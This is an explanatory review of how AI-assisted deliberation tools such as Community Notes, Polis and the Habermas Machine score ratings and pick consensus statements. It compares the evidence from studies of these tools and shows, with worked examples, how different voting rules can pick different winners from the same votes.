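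Goyal and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings, after the adjustment for viewpoint, track the notes' estimated quality. In tests on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. But they had no independent record of which notes were good, so they measured accuracy as agreement with scores that also come from ratings. The method could speed up verdicts, but it rewards raters for agreeing with an emerging consensus, which Alimohammadi and colleagues want to avoid.

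### What the viewpoint factor measures

The viewpoint factor summarizes how people rate notes, and researchers have to check whether it resembles political identity. Its sign is arbitrary because multiplying every factor by −1 would leave all the predictions unchanged, so negative numbers don't inherently mean "left". X's code first fits the model to one set of raters and uses the result as a starting point for the rest. Otherwise, the two sides could swap signs in parts of the data from one run to the next.

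In the United States, the factor closely follows the left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. They then estimated the political positions of X accounts in 13 countries from the politicians those accounts follow. Given one note with a negative factor and one with a positive factor, they could use an account's position on the country's main political divide to tell which was which about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

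That main divide is not always between left and right. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions. A note that both sides rate helpful there may have support from people who trust institutions and people who do not, so it does not necessarily show agreement between left and right.

The boundaries between camps are conventions as well. Li and Bakker count raters between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral, while X's model for delaying notes uses cutoffs of −0.3 and 0.3. A rater with a factor of 0.2 is therefore on one side in the first scheme and neutral in the second.

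A single factor can represent only one divide. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but it reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept the simpler model. That was reasonable for a small American pilot, but the model misses a second divide where one matters.

When people disagree about something the factor doesn't capture, the algorithm can effectively take a majority vote among those who happened to rate the note. Suppose the factor captures left and right, but people also disagree about whether to trust the central bank, and 80% of raters on each side trust it. Those raters give a note citing the bank a 1, and the rest give it a 0. The note averages 0.8 on both sides, so with a general mean of 0.2 its intercept is 0.6, and X shows it. If only 20% of raters on each side had trusted the bank, the intercept would have been 0.

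### Checking volunteers against other users

Volunteers rate the notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of raters supplied a disproportionate share. These raters were selective about what they rated and considerably more polarized than other contributors. In the pilot, most people rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so an account's followers were especially likely to rate notes on its posts.

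The model can correct for some of this. If one side supplies most of the ratings, the factors stop it from winning by numbers alone, as with note A. But the model cannot correct for traits that volunteers on both sides share. If volunteers cared more about sources than most readers do, for example, or had more patience with technical language, their ratings would agree across the scale without representing other users.

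X can check this more directly by inviting randomly chosen users, rather than volunteers, to rate notes. It can score their ratings separately and filter out notes that appeal mainly to volunteers. Suppose a note has an intercept of 0.45 among volunteers but only 0.20 among invited users. If both groups gave many ratings from both sides of the scale, the difference suggests that the volunteers' approval does not extend to users in general. But if the invited users gave only six ratings, regularization could explain much of the gap, so a fair comparison must account for the number of ratings.

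Random invitations also do not guarantee a random sample, because people still decide whether to respond. Users who care about politics may be more likely to accept, which would bring back part of the original problem. Invited users answer the same question as volunteers, so their ratings can correct for who judges a note but not for a mistake both groups share about whether it is true.

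## How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement, and what its experiments show

Unlike Polis and Community Notes, the Habermas Machine writes its own texts, and it discards most of them before anyone in the group sees them. Tessler and colleagues used people's endorsement, expressed as rankings of statements, both to train the system and to evaluate it. The system selects statements by predicting these rankings, and the study's best-known result is that people rank its statements above those of human mediators. The results are more mixed on measures that are further removed from the training data.

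### From private opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question. Each member first has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion is 65 words long. Members never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues compare this to caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party separately before making a proposal to all of them.

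The system turns the paragraphs into a statement in three steps:

1. The generator, a language model with 70 billion parameters, drafts 16 candidate statements from the question and all the opinions.
2. The reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, scores every draft for every member. For each score it uses the question, the draft and that member's own paragraph. The scores give a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts for each member.
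3. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

The system repeats this process until it has four winners. The members then rate and rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze method determines the group's choice. Each member writes a private critique of that choice. The system uses the critiques and the original opinions to draft and select a new set of statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the group's original choice and the revised one.

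*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that voting therefore happens on two levels. Each of the four statements is selected from 16 drafts, so the members vote on only 4 of the 64 drafts. They can reject a draft that the reward model scored highly, but they can't choose one that it scored badly.

Both models learned from earlier participants. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. For the generator, the team collected statements that participants had rated as high in quality and trained the model to write similar ones. For the reward model, the team split each person's ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements gave six pairs, and fitted a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

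chance that a member ranks X above Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

Here x and y are the two statements' scores for that member. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the rankings people gave. The team also trained it to predict whether people would rate a statement's quality as high. Quality ratings therefore influenced both models, and the study also uses them to measure success.

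This specialized training improved predictions in 2024. *habermas machine*, an online explainer of the study and its supplement, describes a test in which the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, to predict people's rankings without extra training. Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Newer general-purpose models may well do better.

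### A five-person election

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory.

Suppose a group discusses whether to lower the voting age to 16. Draft A would lower it for all elections, draft B would lower it for local elections only, and draft C would leave it at 18.

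| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C |
| Two members | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins, even though two of the five members ranked it last and nobody ranked B last. The result would be the same if the three who ranked A above B barely preferred it while the other two detested A, because rankings record only the order of preference.

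Chooi and colleagues conclude that the Schulze method may be the wrong tool for finding common ground, since even a slight majority can override a minority. They recommend a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core, which gives every part of a group blocking power in proportion to its size. Some members can jointly block a statement if:

share of candidates that they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the group

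The two members who dislike A make up 40% of the group, so to block A they must prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. They prefer both B and C, which are 67% of the candidates, so they can block it. The other three members make up 60% of the group, so to block C they must prefer more than 40% of the candidates to it. They prefer both A and B, so they can block it too. Nobody can block B, because the three prefer only A to it and the two prefer only C, and one candidate is only 33% of the total. The standard therefore rules out A and C and leaves B.

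With 16 drafts and five members, one person alone could block a draft if they preferred 13 others to it. Each member could therefore veto their three least favourite drafts, and at least one would always remain.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because a language model often produces near-copies, which split the vote under some rules. Suppose four of seven people like two almost identical drafts and divide evenly between them, while three people like a rival. If only first choices count, the rival wins with three votes to two for each of the others. The Schulze method compares drafts head to head, and each of the similar drafts beats the rival by four to three. Voting theorists call this protection against vote splitting "independence of clones".

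Chooi and colleagues reply with a case where the same protection does harm. Suppose the generator writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if even a slim majority prefers it. Under the proportional veto, the neutral statements count as 99% of the candidates, so even a small minority could block the insulting one.

How often this matters depends on the drafts. If all 16 are versions of B, no voting rule can pick A. Chooi and colleagues also ran simulated elections in which language models played 100 voters with different backgrounds. The results suggest that the Schulze method's winners usually meet the veto standard or come close. On abortion, the topic where the method did worst, its winners would have met the standard if blocking had required an average of 1.1 percentage points more of the candidates. For randomly chosen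 statements the figure was 6.1 points, and for A in the voting-age example it is 6.7. The simulation is weak evidence about real groups of five, but it suggests that the example is a severe case.

### The predecessor and its welfare functions

An earlier version of the system used ratings instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 drafts and predicted how much each member would agree with each one. They then combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual scores into a single group score:

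group score = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement and α sets how much weight goes to the people who agree least. When α is 0, the result is the ordinary mean, which the paper calls utilitarian. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest individual score. The paper calls this last version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

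If everyone in the voting-age example rates their first choice 7 out of 7 and their last choice 1, the winner depends on how they rate B, their shared second choice.

| | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| B, if everyone rates it 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, if everyone rates it 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If everyone rates B at 6, B wins under all three formulas. If everyone rates B at 2, A wins under the first two and B wins only under the third. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the Schulze method can't distinguish a compromise that everyone likes from one that everyone dislikes less than the alternative. But adding up ratings requires assuming that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues say they did for simplicity.

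In the experiment, the choice of formula had no reliable effect on the average agreement or the lowest rating in a group. The drafts may have been too similar for the formulas to rank them very differently. Selecting the best of 16 drafts, rather than using a single draft, raised agreement less than a third as much as training the generator did.

In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements are tailored to the group. For some statements, they secretly withheld the opinions of one or two members from the generator, then asked all five members to rate the result. Members whose opinions were withheld agreed less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but their quality ratings were not significantly lower. The generator was therefore not just writing statements that please everyone. The test also shows that people can separate quality from agreement to some extent,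 although Bakker and colleagues warn that participants may use one as a stand-in for the other.

Of the discussions where members started on opposite sides, 41% produced at least one statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with. Participants also preferred the statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time. This comparison was easy to win because nobody had written those opinions to represent the group. The 2024 study therefore compared the machine with human mediators, and it also added the critique round and the ranked voting.

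### What later systems have changed

The Habermas Machine applies its voting rule only after the generator has written complete drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead build fairness into the writing process. They represent each member by a language model that estimates how likely that person is to choose each next word or word fragment. The system then searches for the statement that does best for the least satisfied member. If one wording has probabilities of 50% and 2% for two members, and another has 20% and 10%, the system chooses the second because 10% is higher than 2%.

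Statements from this method matched the least satisfied member's views better than the Habermas Machine's statements did. But language models stood in for the members, and the measure is close to what the method optimizes. Whether real dissenters would be happier with the result is still unknown.

*Habermolt* keeps the Schulze method but removes the fixed rounds. When an AI agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents update their votes, so the winner can change at any time. The developers found that opinions agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without interviews opened with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, but it suggests that the model's own tendencies can displace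 the views of the people it represents.

In the Communications of the ACM article *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra observes that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not how participants' attitudes towards each other changed. A different approach, which uses AI before a discussion and leaves the discussion to people, partly answers this complaint.

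In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 391 groups of three Americans to different kinds of preparation. Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. All the groups then discussed a policy by text chat.

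Li and colleagues rated the chats on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures, among other things, how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected without AI. After talking to the chatbot, people also reported more empathy for opponents.

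This measure is much further from the intervention than an endorsement rating would be, because it scores what people later wrote to each other. But it isn't fully independent of the intervention, because the chatbot asked people to consider opposing views and the index gives higher scores for doing so. The same language model also served as both chatbot and judge, although the team checked its scores against a second model and human readers.

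### The evidence, measure by measure

Tessler and colleagues registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose flattering results afterwards. Some of their measures overlap much more than others with what the system learned to produce.

| Measure | Judge | Overlap with training | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between the machine's statement and a human mediator's | Group members | High | 56% to 44% for the machine | Members like its statements somewhat more |
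| Ratings of endorsement and quality | Group members | High | Both higher for the machine | The same, with better perceived arguments |
| Ratings of clarity, fairness and other qualities | 155 outside raters | Low | Clearer, with no significant difference in fairness or minority inclusion | Better writing |
| Revisions made with and without critiques | Group members | High | Members prefer those made with critiques | The system makes use of critiques |
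| Positions on the issue before and after | Group members | Low | Group agreement rises by about 8 points | Members' positions converge |
| Weight of minority opinions in the text | Text-analysis software | Low | 0.29, then 0.36 after critiques | Statements take minority positions into account on average |

The results with high overlap are good evidence about what members prefer, but not about fairness.

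### Human mediators and outside raters

For the comparison with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Neither they nor the machine had a critique round. The result therefore shows that the machine can beat briefly trained amateurs at a first draft, but not how it would compare with an experienced mediator who can talk to people and revise.

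The comparison was fair in one respect, because both the machine's statements and the human mediators' were meant to win the group's approval. The machine's advantage was modest. If half a group would otherwise give a statement at least a certain endorsement rating, the estimated effect would raise that share to about 58%. The equivalent figure for quality ratings is about 61%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length influenced the ratings. Its advantage in endorsement remained after the team adjusted for length.

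Participants in the standard procedure knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which may have affected their ratings. In a letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design and see it as objective. The study didn't test this directly, since nobody showed people the same text under a human and a machine label. But the concern applies mainly to comparisons with human writing, because it can't easily explain a preference between two machine-written statements.

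The outside raters also judged the machine's statements less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion. But they considered nine qualities, and with that many tests some differences will look significant by chance. Only the finding that the machine's statements were clearer and more informative would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

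The raters found no significant difference between the machine's and the humans' statements in fairness, inclusion of the minority's view or polarization. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless reports that outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The detailed results don't support that, but they don't prove that the machine and the humans were equally fair either, because a study of this size could miss a small difference.

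### Whether critiques improve the statement

Participants in the three main groups, 1,692 people in total, preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it even if it was no better, either to justify the effort they had just put into criticizing the first one or because it came later.

The team tested this with another 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the statements that members then saw. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their critiques, even after adjustment for length. Since everyone had made the same effort and all the statements came from the machine, neither effort nor trust in machines explains the difference. This is one of the study's strongest results, although endorsement is again the measure. It shows that critiques add information about what members will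 accept, beyond what their original opinions provide.

### Whether groups end up less divided

Before and after the discussions, the team asked participants whether they agreed or disagreed with a sentence about each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". The group agreement score is the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60.

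Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main groups of participants. One person changing sides in a group of five adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first of the three groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side increased from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated the other members' written opinions instead of group statements, and agreement within their groups stayed about the same. The difference between the two procedures' effects on agreement was statistically significant, but the comparison can't isolate the cause, because people who only read opinions also wrote no critiques and had no shared text to vote on.

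The machine may not be essential either, since showing people a common proposal seems to matter more than who writes it. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in discussions where the human mediator's statement won, and *habermas machine* notes that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did.

Among discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority also grew more often (29–32%) than the minority (20–26%). Some of the rise in agreement therefore came from dissenters joining the larger side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether this happened because people saw too many statements that favoured the majority, but found no significant link between the share of such statements and how far people moved. This makes repetition a less likely cause, but the machine may still have written the majority's case more persuasively.

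### How much weight minority opinions get

To see whose views the statements reflect, the team used software that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" and a plain "no", and located every opinion and group statement along it. The method is rough but informative, since an opinion's place on the line explained 41% of the variation in the positions people reported themselves.

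The team then estimated how far the minority pulled each statement towards its side:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The team found a minority weight, w, of 0.29 for the first statements and 0.36 for the revised ones. If the majority's opinions average +0.6 on the line and the minority's average −0.4, these weights put the first statement at +0.31 and the revised one at +0.24. The minority made up 29% of members on average, so the first statements weighted it in proportion to its size and the revised ones gave it extra weight. Critiques appear to help the people left dissatisfied by the first vote.

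The minority's average weight of 0.29 is evidence against the worry that the system ignores minorities, because nobody trained the system to achieve any particular weight. But Chooi and colleagues stress that this figure is an average and doesn't guarantee any weight to a particular group. If a minority had a weight of 0 in one discussion and 0.58 in another, the average would still be 0.29.

The weight also measures only a statement's position, not the reasons it includes. A statement could take a fair midpoint on lowering the voting age and still omit the minority's main argument. The outside raters assessed inclusion more directly and found that the machine had no advantage over human mediators.

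The result may not hold in large groups, where some researchers expect statements to become bland. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well various language models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time. On both questions in its case study, every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves a minority less well than other opinions. Those models used no simulated election or critiques, so the finding doesn't contradict the weights of 0.29 and 0.36, but it comes from a group 200 times as large as the Habermas Machine's.

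### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the system on a more representative sample, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. The foundation selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and, unlike most citizens' assemblies, heard no expert testimony.

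Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and group agreement rose again. This is good evidence that the main results don't depend on the kind of people who join research platforms. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a real assembly, where members know that a government may act on their words.

All the small groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence of a shared shift was weaker on the questions about encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

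Separate groups may have moved similarly because people find the same arguments convincing once they consider them. But every group used the same machine, so a slant in its writing could also explain the pattern. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and the team concludes that bias in the model did not drive the changes.

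That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The estimate was positive, and a test of this size could miss a moderate effect. The check also measures which side each statement favored, not how persuasive it was. The assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same nine questions without the machine, so the cause of the movement is uncertain.

### When people prefer the group's words to their own

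After each discussion, the team asked participants what best expressed their current view. They chose the final group opinion in 66.6% of cases and the opinion they had written at the start in 33.3%. This could mean that the machine succeeded in representing what people already thought, or that it influenced them to change their views.

Another question in the same survey helps to separate the two. People said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases, had not changed in 60.3% and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Even if everyone who moved closer also chose the group's statement, they would account for only 30.1 of the 66.6 percentage points. So in at least 36.5% of cases, more than half of the 66.6%, people chose the group's statement without reporting any movement towards the group.

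Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Many people apparently found that the statement expressed their existing view better than the paragraph they had written in five minutes, which is plausible because the machine's statements were longer and more polished. Up to 30.1 points could reflect influence, and the true figure may be higher because people don't always notice when their views change. People often enter a discussion hoping to learn something, so influence isn't a failure in itself. But a person whose view has moved towards a statement can no longer judge independently how well it represented their original view. The opinions people wrote at the start are a better standard for that.

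*habermas machine* describes a session from the study's supplement that shows how a statement can both represent a group's views and influence them. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mentioned some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it, and suggested that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which none of the five had proposed. Four of them eventually agreed that the government should not fine people who don't vote, and one still dissented. The suggestion may have been a helpful compromise, but it can't have been a summary of what the members had written.

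Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it because it fairly describes the range of opinions, including where the group still disagrees. The researchers call this "settled disagreement". Such a statement would be useful to a council or a negotiating team, which often needs to know exactly where people disagree.

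The reply doesn't fit well with how the team measured endorsement. Someone could say they personally agree with a statement because they share its conclusion or because they think it describes the discussion accurately, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. If the second is common, the more relevant measure is the outside raters' judgement of whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, and on that measure the machine did not significantly outperform the amateurs.

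## Why the same votes can yield different winners

People answer different questions in Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine, so comparing the systems' outputs can't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. This section therefore uses an invented example in which the votes stay fixed and only the rule changes.

### Three rules and three winners

One hundred residents of a town each vote on the same three statements about a bus lane. Group A has 70 people, who mostly take the bus, and group B has 30, who mostly drive.

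| | Group A accepts | Group B accepts | Total support | Group-informed consensus | Lowest group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1: a permanent lane | 70 | 12 | 82 | 0.401 | 40.0% |
| Statement 2: a rush-hour lane | 63 | 17 | 80 | 0.500 | 56.7% |
| Statement 3: a six-month trial | 46 | 20 | 66 | 0.428 | 65.7% |

The permanent lane wins on total support. The rush-hour lane wins on group-informed consensus, the score Polis uses, with 64/72 × 18/32 = 0.500. The trial wins under the maximin rule (last column), which ranks statements by their acceptance rate in the group that likes each one least.

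Total support gives every person the same weight and leaves the fewest people with a statement they reject. It can disappoint a minority, as when 18 of the 30 people in group B reject the permanent lane but unanimous support in group A outweighs their opposition. The minority can be large. Halpern and colleagues point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list ranked by total support contains only statements from the first set.

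Maximin protects the least satisfied group, but doing so can disappoint many people. Choosing the trial over the rush-hour lane gains three supporters in group B and loses 17 in group A. The trial would still win under maximin even if only 40 of the 70 people in group A accepted it.

Group-informed consensus favors one option over another when the proportional gain in support in one group outweighs the proportional loss in the other. Switching from the permanent lane to the rush-hour lane lowers support in group A by a tenth but raises it in group B by more than 40%, so the score rises. Switching from the rush-hour lane to the trial lowers support in group A by 27% and raises it in group B by only 18%, so the score falls. The rule protects small groups because it gives each group's proportional change equal weight, whatever the group's size. The result can disappoint people in both groups.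 Here, seven bus users think a rush-hour lane is too little, and 13 drivers don't want one at all.

### Moving a group boundary

Now suppose the software divides group A into groups of 50 and 20. Nobody changes a vote, but all seven bus users who reject the rush-hour lane end up in the group of 20.

| | Group A1 (50 people) | Group A2 (20 people) | Group B (30 people) | Group-informed consensus |
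|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lane | 50 | 20 | 12 | 0.380 |
| Rush-hour lane | 50 | 13 | 17 | 0.351 |
| Six-month trial | 32 | 14 | 20 | 0.284 |

Group-informed consensus now picks the permanent lane, the statement that group B likes least. The 30 drivers supplied one of the two numbers that Polis multiplied when there were two groups, but with three groups they supply one of three, and the bus users supply the other two. Splitting the bus users, who are the majority, into two groups has therefore given them more influence, although the score is meant to reduce it.

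The winner depends on where the boundary between groups falls as well as on the number of groups. If five of the seven dissenting bus users had been in the group of 50 and the other two in the group of 20, the rush-hour lane would have scored 0.430 and won again.

Maximin still picks the trial after the split, with a lowest share of 64%, but a different boundary could change its winner too. If the group of 20 had included only 10 of the trial's 46 supporters in group A, the trial's lowest share would have been 50%, and the rush-hour lane would have won. Only total support gives the same winner wherever the boundary is drawn, because it ignores groups.

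This instability matters in practice because Gelauff found that the number of groups Polis reports depends partly on the software's design. A convener can check the effect by rescoring the top statements with different numbers of groups before announcing a winner.

### A list in place of a winner

Any single winner leaves out the people who reject it. The alternative is a short list of statements, each reflecting the views of different people. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines a guarantee for such lists, balanced justified representation, and uses a language model to write lists intended to meet it.

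Suppose a list of k statements has to represent n people. The list meets the guarantee if there is a way to match each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement, that overlooks no group. The matching overlooks a group if:

- the group has at least n/k members;
- some statement, whether or not it is on the list, would get at least a certain rating from all of them;
- each of them rates their own matched statement below that level.

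With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to claim a place on the list. Suppose 30 residents would all rate "build a cycle lane instead" as an excellent summary of their view. Under the guarantee, at most 19 of them can then be matched to a statement they rate below excellent. The 18 drivers who reject the permanent lane are too few to claim a place on a list of five. On a list of six, the threshold falls to 17, so they could claim one if they agreed on a statement.

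The requirement of equal numbers prevents a misleading list. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side gives everybody something to agree with, which satisfies the standard used by Halpern and colleagues, but it makes the group look evenly divided. The sequel's version of the requirement counts words instead of statements, so the majority's view would get nine tenths of the text.

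The guarantee also discourages vagueness. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a list with room for two statements. Each person has a precise statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. There are also two bland statements, which both people rate 2. Some related standards add up each person's ratings across the list, so they favour the two bland statements, which give each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two precise ones.

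To build a list of five statements for 100 people, the system looks for a statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

If 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5, then at least one of them must rate a statement on the list at least 5. Until the system first sets one of these people aside, all 20 are available, so it could choose their statement. The statement it chooses at that step must therefore also have 20 people rating it at least 5, including the person it sets aside.

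The proof assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In tests on a seven-point scale, predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from people's real ratings by an average of 0.93 points. Boehmer and colleagues show that if predictions can be wrong by up to one point, the guarantee can weaken by two points, and that no other method could guarantee more. An average error of 0.93 probably includes many errors larger than one point, so the proof alone can't show that a real list is representative, and people still have to rate the list.

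Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy, produced a list of five statements, and had another 100 residents rate them. They then matched 20 raters to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

That figure is less impressive next to the baseline. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements, 78 people gave their matched statement one of those two ratings. Matching people to statements after they have rated them raises this count for any varied list. The researchers also looked for overlooked groups by testing each list against the statements on the other. The largest such group had five people for the system's list and nine for the baseline's, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation.

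The pilot is good evidence that five statements can represent most people well on a divisive subject. The average rating across all statements was only 2.74 out of 6, so a typical single statement would have done much worse. The pilot is weaker evidence that the elaborate procedure is better than asking a model for a list.

Boehmer and colleagues compared their own system with four alternatives, using drug reviews and comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their system produced the highest predicted satisfaction in every case. They could not ask the people who had written the texts, so they used a second, differently prompted predictor to measure satisfaction, since the system's own predictions would have favoured it. This avoids the most obvious circularity, but both predictors used GPT-4o. Their scores were also fairly weakly correlated, so at least one predictor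 must be a rather poor guide to what people think.

### Comparing the rules on real votes

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applied several selection rules to the same votes. The data came from Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis, where Americans had answered six questions about the right to protest. Between 105 and 307 people answered each question. Each person voted on only a few of the others' answers, and a statistical model predicted the missing votes.

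The study compared total support, maximin across self-reported political groups, a diversity rule that spreads its choices across the range of opinions, and three proportional rules. Each proportional rule approximates a different standard: the one used by Halpern and colleagues, balanced justified representation, or a new version of balanced justified representation that also avoids choosing similar statements. The results below are mainly for the two questions the researchers classed as controversial.

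| Measure of the list | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of people who accept nothing on it | Proportional rules do best on very short lists; total support does no better than random choice |
| The same share in the median political group | Similar |
| Best acceptance rate across all political groups | Maximin does best; proportional rules are about level with total support |
| Gap between the list and the opinion least like anything on it | The diversity rule does best; total support usually does worst |
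| Share of redundant statements | The diversity rule does best; proportional rules usually beat total support and maximin on short lists |

Some of these wins are uninformative. Maximin is designed to maximize acceptance across political groups, and the diversity rule to minimize the gap in coverage, so each wins on its own measure. The proportional rules also have a built-in advantage on the first measure, because they favor statements that appeal to people who don't yet accept anything on the list.

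The total-support list, made up of the most popular statements, left at least as many people with nothing to accept as a random list did. This is probably because popular statements resemble one another, so the second one mostly pleases people who already accepted the first. The results also suggest that proportionality sacrifices little common ground, since the proportional lists usually included a statement about as acceptable across political groups as the best one on the total-support list.

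Hafid and colleagues conclude that no rule is best on every measure, but that their new rule is the best compromise for very short lists. The evidence for that ranking is weak because it depends heavily on two questions and on predicted votes. Maximin was also a strong compromise, but it requires information about people's politics, which a platform may not have.

To check the results against complete votes, the team used data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, where members of 174 five-person groups had rated each other's opinions. The pattern was similar, except that total support did best when the list contained a single statement. This had to happen, although the researchers call it unexpected, because the most popular statement is the one that leaves the fewest people with nothing they accept. Proportional rules can do better only when the list has two or more statements.

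*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024), an MIT thesis, tested whether participants would notice the difference, which rescoring old votes can't show. Its randomized trial, with a nationally representative sample, compared Polis's summary with two others. One used a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to cover all perspectives. The other used a method from argumentation theory to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. Participants reported how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

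This standard is independent of both methods, because neither selected comments by predicting how well represented people would feel. The social-choice summary could have met its mathematical target and still left people feeling poorly represented. But people can feel represented by a summary that represents them inaccurately, and they can't easily tell whether it omits somebody else's concerns. The trial also compared whole methods, so it doesn't establish that proportionality caused the difference. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real deliberations.

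### Whether the choice of rule is arbitrary

The same votes can produce three winners, depending on the procedure. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, but they don't conclude that every procedure is equally good or that consensus is whatever the software's designer wants it to be. They say that a reasonable representation of the collective will must respond to real changes in what people want, and that it can still be wrong.

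The bus-lane example supports the more limited view. The designer's choice of rule matters only when gaining support in one group means losing it in another. The rules disagree in the example because the statements involve that trade-off. If 20 drivers had accepted the permanent lane instead of 12, it would have won under all three rules.

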